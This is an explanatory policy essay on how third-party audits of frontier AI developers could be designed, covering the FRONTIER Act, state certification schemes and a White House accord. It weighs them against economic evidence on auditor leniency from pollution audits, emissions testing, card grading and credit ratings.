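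The IVO would assess whether a developer's precautions are good enough for the benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risks. This standard resembles the cutoff of 0.4 in the illustration, because it counts harm to outsiders as well as benefits to buyers. However, it covers only certain kinds of incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Each IVO would propose its own testing methods when it applied for a licence, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were adequate.

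An IVO would have to report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. A developer therefore could not hide a bad result and try another IVO, although it could still choose an IVO whose approved methods suited it. The report would describe any weaknesses, the fixes needed and any limits on the IVO's access, so readers would learn far more from it than from a pass/fail certificate. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

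The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes, and that the developer had failed to make them. Bova and colleagues recommend a similar incentive, but the reward here is permission to keep selling to developers rather than a government payment. Losing the licence is also the main penalty an IVO would face, because the bill protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, except when their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury.

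The bill would require a separate yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, and would forbid developers from making payment for that audit depend on the result. The section on IVOs contains no such ban, although the Under Secretary would have to write conflict-of-interest rules and could include one. That section also does not limit how often a developer may change its IVO. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on how competitive and independent the market is.

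The bill's sponsors introduced it on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In late August, one sponsor was still pushing for a committee to take it up in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. If enacted, it would stop states from adding their own requirements for auditing developers' catastrophic risks (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

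Two state designs use the courts to reward certification. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, reports that Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 setting up a multi-year pilot. The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and a developer certified by one of them would have an advantage in court but not complete protection. California's SB 813, which failed in the 2026 session, would have gone further by shielding developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the attorney general.

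In Lizzeri's model, sellers pay for a certificate to escape buyers' suspicion. Under SB 813, a certificate would also have saved developers the cost of lawsuits, so they might have paid for one even if buyers learned nothing from it.

The White House has relied on voluntary pledges. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December they agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by January 31, 2027, so the auditors could start work before the standards exist. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

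| Design | Status | Who picks and pays the auditor | Who controls the standard | What happens to the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, not passed | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The Commerce Department, with tests that IVOs propose | The government gets the full report and the public gets a redacted one |
| Connecticut pilot | Law | Typically the developer | IVOs that the state approves | A certificate helps the developer in court |
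| California SB 813 | Failed | Typically the developer | A private body that the attorney general accredits | A certificate shields the developer from some lawsuits |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | The developer | The developer | An independent board committee oversees the findings |

The accord also does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Her company sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications, but the concern is sound, because a reader who sees only that a system passed cannot tell how thorough the audit was. Suppose 20 of 100 systems are unsafe and safe systems always pass. If a quick audit catches half of the unsafe systems, 11%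 of those that pass are unsafe. If a thorough audit catches 95% of the unsafe systems, about 1% of those that pass are unsafe.

Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI assurance levels that would make this difference visible. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Unlike a pass/fail result, the levels are graded, but they measure how much confidence an audit deserves rather than how safe the system is. A thorough audit can still find that a model is dangerous, so readers would need both the assurance level and the findings.

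### Insurance instead of paid referees

Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects to any design in which developers choose and pay their own IVOs. An IVO that depends on repeat business has a reason to grade leniently, and developers who shop around for audits reward lenient IVOs with their business.

Supporters of IVOs reply that the licence prevents this. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the model, says the government could revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails in practice. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, adds that IVOs would have reputations to protect, since no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or expensive. But those faults inconvenience developers, while a reputation for leniency could attract them. The argument that IVOs won't be lax therefore depends mostly on the licence.

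Weil answers that to police verifiers well, the government needs a public body with enough expertise to question their technical judgments and enough independence to resist powerful companies. If it had such a body, it would have much less reason to outsource verification. This is a serious problem for the red-teaming example, where the expert group would need those same abilities. IVOs could still be useful, because reviewing another organisation's tests can take fewer people than designing and running them.

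Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance and let insurers check the developers. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk pays for the mistake in claims, while one that overestimates it loses the client. The insurer could hire the same specialists as an IVO and make coverage depend on safety improvements. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims. Those tasks require less knowledge of AI.

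Weil also disputes a favourite example of IVO supporters, Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on electrical products. The organisation began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but Weil argues that the arrangement still works because the products' buyers are usually the ones at risk. With advanced AI, much of the danger falls on people who never bought it.

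The earlier illustration shows how insurance could help. If developers are liable for the 0.4 of outside harm and pay a premium of 0.4 to cover it, a system worth less than 0.4 to its buyer loses money. A certifier that maximises its own income would then choose a cutoff of 0.4, and the government would not need to penalise lax certification. This assumes that courts can trace the harm to the developer and that the insurer can pay for all of it.

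Weil concedes that the second condition fails for the most extreme risks. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and no private insurer could cover a loss of that size. Such disasters are also unlikely in any given year, so they would barely affect premiums, and an insurer would have no more at stake in them than a paid auditor would. If half of the expected harm in the illustration came from disasters too large for insurers to cover, the premium and the cutoff would both fall to 0.2.

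For these risks, Weil would keep public oversight and require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, with liability for false ones. He also suggests making all leading developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes, as US law does for nuclear reactor operators. He argues that insurance would still reduce extreme risks indirectly, because precautions such as better security and containment help against both small and large disasters. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of $1 billion in damage is far below $16 trillion, so insurers could probably cover some of the incidents that count as catastrophic under the bill.

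## Evidence from markets where firms buy their own audits

The theory predicts that competition between auditors pushes honest ones towards full disclosure but gives dishonest ones more reason to sell a pass. Economists have studied both effects in industries where firms have been buying their own audits for decades. None of the field studies below involves AI, so applying their findings to AI developers requires inference.

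### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants must file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who measures pollution on three visits a year and reports to both the plant and the state regulator. The scheme's rules include many of the safeguards of a licensing system. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, no audit firm may serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that files false reports can lose its certification.

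*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, a little under $500 at the time. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were apparently skipping the measurements and just selling the report.

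The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants to follow new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
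- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old rules. They found that 56% of readings were within the legal limit, whereas auditors had reported about 85%. At least a third of the readings that auditors passed were therefore over the limit.

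The reports for airborne particles show how the auditors misreported pollution. They put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. The auditors seem to have written down a safe-looking number by default, whether a plant was clean or dirty. The regulator could learn very little from these reports, much like the empty certificate in Lizzeri's model. But Lizzeri's certifier conceals information and earns a large rent, while these auditors lied and charged less than an honest audit would have cost.

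Under the new rules, the gap between reported and actual compliance fell from 29 percentage points to about 5. About one in twelve passing readings was then false. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly through cleaner wastewater. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues link this to the fact that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. It had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten in the year before the study, so plants had reason to fear an honest report. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction,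 since a few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the treated plants got them all together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants can choose their auditors, auditors can still win business by being known as lenient, even when someone re-checks their readings. A fixed fee doesn't stop a plant from adding a bribe if nobody re-checks. There is some separate evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped, because the pollution they reported at treated plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when that pay began, but this comparison was not randomised.

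The Gujarat result is a warning for the FRONTIER Act. Gujarat's regulator also received every report, but it gave most of them only a cursory review because it did not believe them. The remedy would be harder to apply to AI. A second team with the same instruments can re-measure a chimney within days, but evaluators of AI models do not yet agree on what to measure. Random assignment also needs a pool of comparable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, far more than the handful that could examine a frontier model in depth.

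### Finer grades from new graders

Sports card grading offers a test of Lizzeri's result that competition can lead certifiers to reveal more. Collectors pay more for cards in good condition, and owners can pay a professional grader to certify a card's condition. Jin, Kato and List (2010), in *That's News to Me! Information Revelation in Professional Certification Markets*, ran field experiments with card traders. The first grader's certificates gave inexperienced traders new information but added little to what experienced dealers already knew. Graders that entered later used more precise signals and finer grades than the first.

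The second finding fits the theory, although a new grader might also choose a finer scale to stand out. The first finding shows that even the original certifier gave some buyers useful information. Lizzeri's model allows for this, because the owner of a high-quality card can keep and enjoy it, and a certifier has to reveal more when good products are worth more to their owners.

Insurance is a similar case. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites a study by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, which found that insurers' ratings became more informative when Standard & Poor's began competing with A.M. Best, until then the only rater.

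Card dealers can also inspect a card themselves, which probably helps keep graders honest. Few customers of an AI developer could check an audit of its model that way.

### When rivals compete on leniency

Lizzeri's result that competition can produce full disclosure depends on the assumption that certifiers cannot lie. If they can, owners of bad products will look for the certifier most willing to pass their products, and competition gives them more certifiers to choose from.

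Buyers could punish a lax certifier by paying less for the products it passes, but they lose this protection when the law treats every licensed certifier's pass as equal. For example, a car owner who needs an emissions certificate to keep driving legally has no reason to prefer one from a strict garage.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examines 28 million vehicle emissions tests that 11,423 licensed private stations carried out in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not compete on price. The paper compares pass rates at stations with more and fewer rivals within 0.2 miles, controlling for neighbourhood and for each car's make, model, age and mileage.

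Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, that amounts to passing slightly more than one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. The effect shrank with each additional rival but continued up to the sixth. New stations, which had few regular customers, responded to competition with more leniency than established ones.

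Stations near many rivals might differ in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues looked at cases where competition should have little or no effect. Some stations test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars or a utility's vans, and cannot lose customers to a rival. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby stations. Competition also had little effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch stations. It had a larger effect on cars from 2000 or earlier, which a mechanic can more easily get through the test by clearing their fault codes. Unmeasured differences between neighbourhoods would not easily explain all three patterns.

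Fixed fees did not prevent leniency because stations had more to gain from repair work than from testing. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. As a rough illustration, suppose a returning customer also spends $2,200 a year on servicing, half of it gross profit. About 42% of customers return, so an 11% drop in that rate would cost the station around $50 per failed car, several times the $11 test fee. An AI auditor that also sells consulting, or hopes for next year's contract, would face a similar temptation even if the law banned fees that depend on the audit's result.

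In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 inspections of stations, some of them undercover, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Competition affected results despite this enforcement, although the effect was small compared with other researchers' estimates of total cheating. Studies in California, Mexico and New York, mostly of an older test that was easier to fake, suggest that between 20% and 50% of cars that should fail get a fraudulent pass. A station with no rivals nearby can still want a customer's repair business, so reducing competition would not remove the problem.

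### The record of credit rating agencies

Credit ratings are closer to Lizzeri's model, because investors use them to decide what to pay for a bond. But regulators also use them, for instance to limit which bonds a pension fund may hold or to set how much capital an insurer must hold. An inflated rating can therefore be valuable to a bond issuer even if investors know it is inflated.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the credit rating business. Fitch, a much smaller agency, grew through mergers and acquisitions from the late 1990s. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied between industries, so Becker and Milbourn could use data from 1995 to 2006 to compare how the two older agencies behaved where Fitch became a serious rival and where it did not.

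The older agencies gave better ratings where Fitch's share was higher. An increase of 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) in Fitch's share went with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one firm in five. Comparing each firm only with itself over time reduces this to one in nine, a result that is only weakly significant. For individual bonds, the figure is about one in seventeen.

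The ratings also became less informative. They explained less of the difference in bond yields and were worse at predicting default. In one calculation, firms with a low, "speculative" rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with a higher, "investment-grade" rating when competition was weak, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was strong. This loss of information is more worrying than the general rise in ratings, because investors could adjust for the rise but could not recover the lost information.

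Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition reduced the future profits that had made a good reputation worth protecting, as the models of bribery predict. Audit shopping is an unlikely explanation because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate almost all publicly issued American corporate bonds, whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer can't hide a bad rating by refusing to buy it.

In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) questioned this result. They found that the effect of Fitch's market share depends on whether the analysis controls for industry characteristics. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries whose ratings would have been higher anyway. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out by predicting Fitch's later growth from its 1995 market share alone, but industries were not assigned to Fitch at random. Their study also leaves out mortgage-backed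 securities, so it provides little evidence about the ratings that failed in the 2008 financial crisis.

Competition seems to work better among stock analysts than among rating agencies. Becker and Milbourn cite Hong and Kacperczyk's finding that analysts' work benefits from it, and point to two differences that might explain why. Investors pay for analysts' work indirectly, while issuers pay for their own ratings. Analysts also make short-term forecasts that can soon be checked, whereas a bond may not mature for ten or twenty years. An audit of catastrophic AI risk resembles a bond rating in both ways, because the developer would usually pay for it and the disaster may never happen.

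There is some direct evidence that payment by issuers matters. Duflo and colleagues describe a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

Rating agencies used to charge investors. They switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. A public AI audit would have the same problem, since customers could read it for free. Insurers, governments or a compulsory levy on developers are therefore more realistic alternatives to direct payment by the developer than charging customers.

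### Who audits other high-risk industries

Governments have often done part of the auditing themselves. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes in *Public vs Private Bodies*, most of them American, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. They scored each regime on how uncertain and severe the risks to outsiders were, how costly it was to verify a firm's claims and how sensitive the information was, and measured how concentrated the industry was.

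Public bodies were more involved where these scores were high. In aviation, they take a large part in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only oversees the auditors. Advanced AI looks more like aviation because it has a few large developers, uncertain risks and closely guarded technical information.

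Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies participate directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors could handle governance reviews, security audits and tests that only need ordinary access to the model. A large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public staff for this, though they call the estimate rough.

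The comparison shows what governments have chosen, but Stein and colleagues say they did not measure whether the regimes work or establish what causes the pattern. Oversight can also fail in industries with heavy public involvement, such as aviation, where Hadfield and Clark's own example is the Federal Aviation Administration's supervision of Boeing. Still, the pattern is evidence against assuming that industries as risky as advanced AI normally rely on a market of private auditors.

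### What outsiders know about frontier AI audits

Too little is publicly known about audits of the most advanced AI models to tell whether developers' payments or choice of auditor influence the findings. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When developers do give evaluators deeper access, they usually negotiate a separate contract each time and rarely publish the terms. Developers can also strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator may publish.

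In Lizzeri's model, buyers know the disclosure rule, so they can tell what a missing result means. If an evaluator's contract is private, a reader who sees no mention of a dangerous capability cannot tell whether the evaluator looked for it and found nothing, never looked, or agreed to leave it out. Publishing the contract terms would help readers interpret the omission, even if the findings had to stay confidential.

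Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties to developers and work under standard terms that make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable audit. They also want waiting periods for staff who move between developers and auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the current arrangements first-hand, but their employers could also gain from greater demand for audits.

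They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation. Experience in Gujarat suggests that such a body would need to repeat some of the tests itself, since the threat of losing certification did little there until someone began checking the readings. For AI, that would mean giving a second team the same access to the same version of the model, including any internal information the first team used. Developers would have to agree to this in advance or be legally required to allow it.
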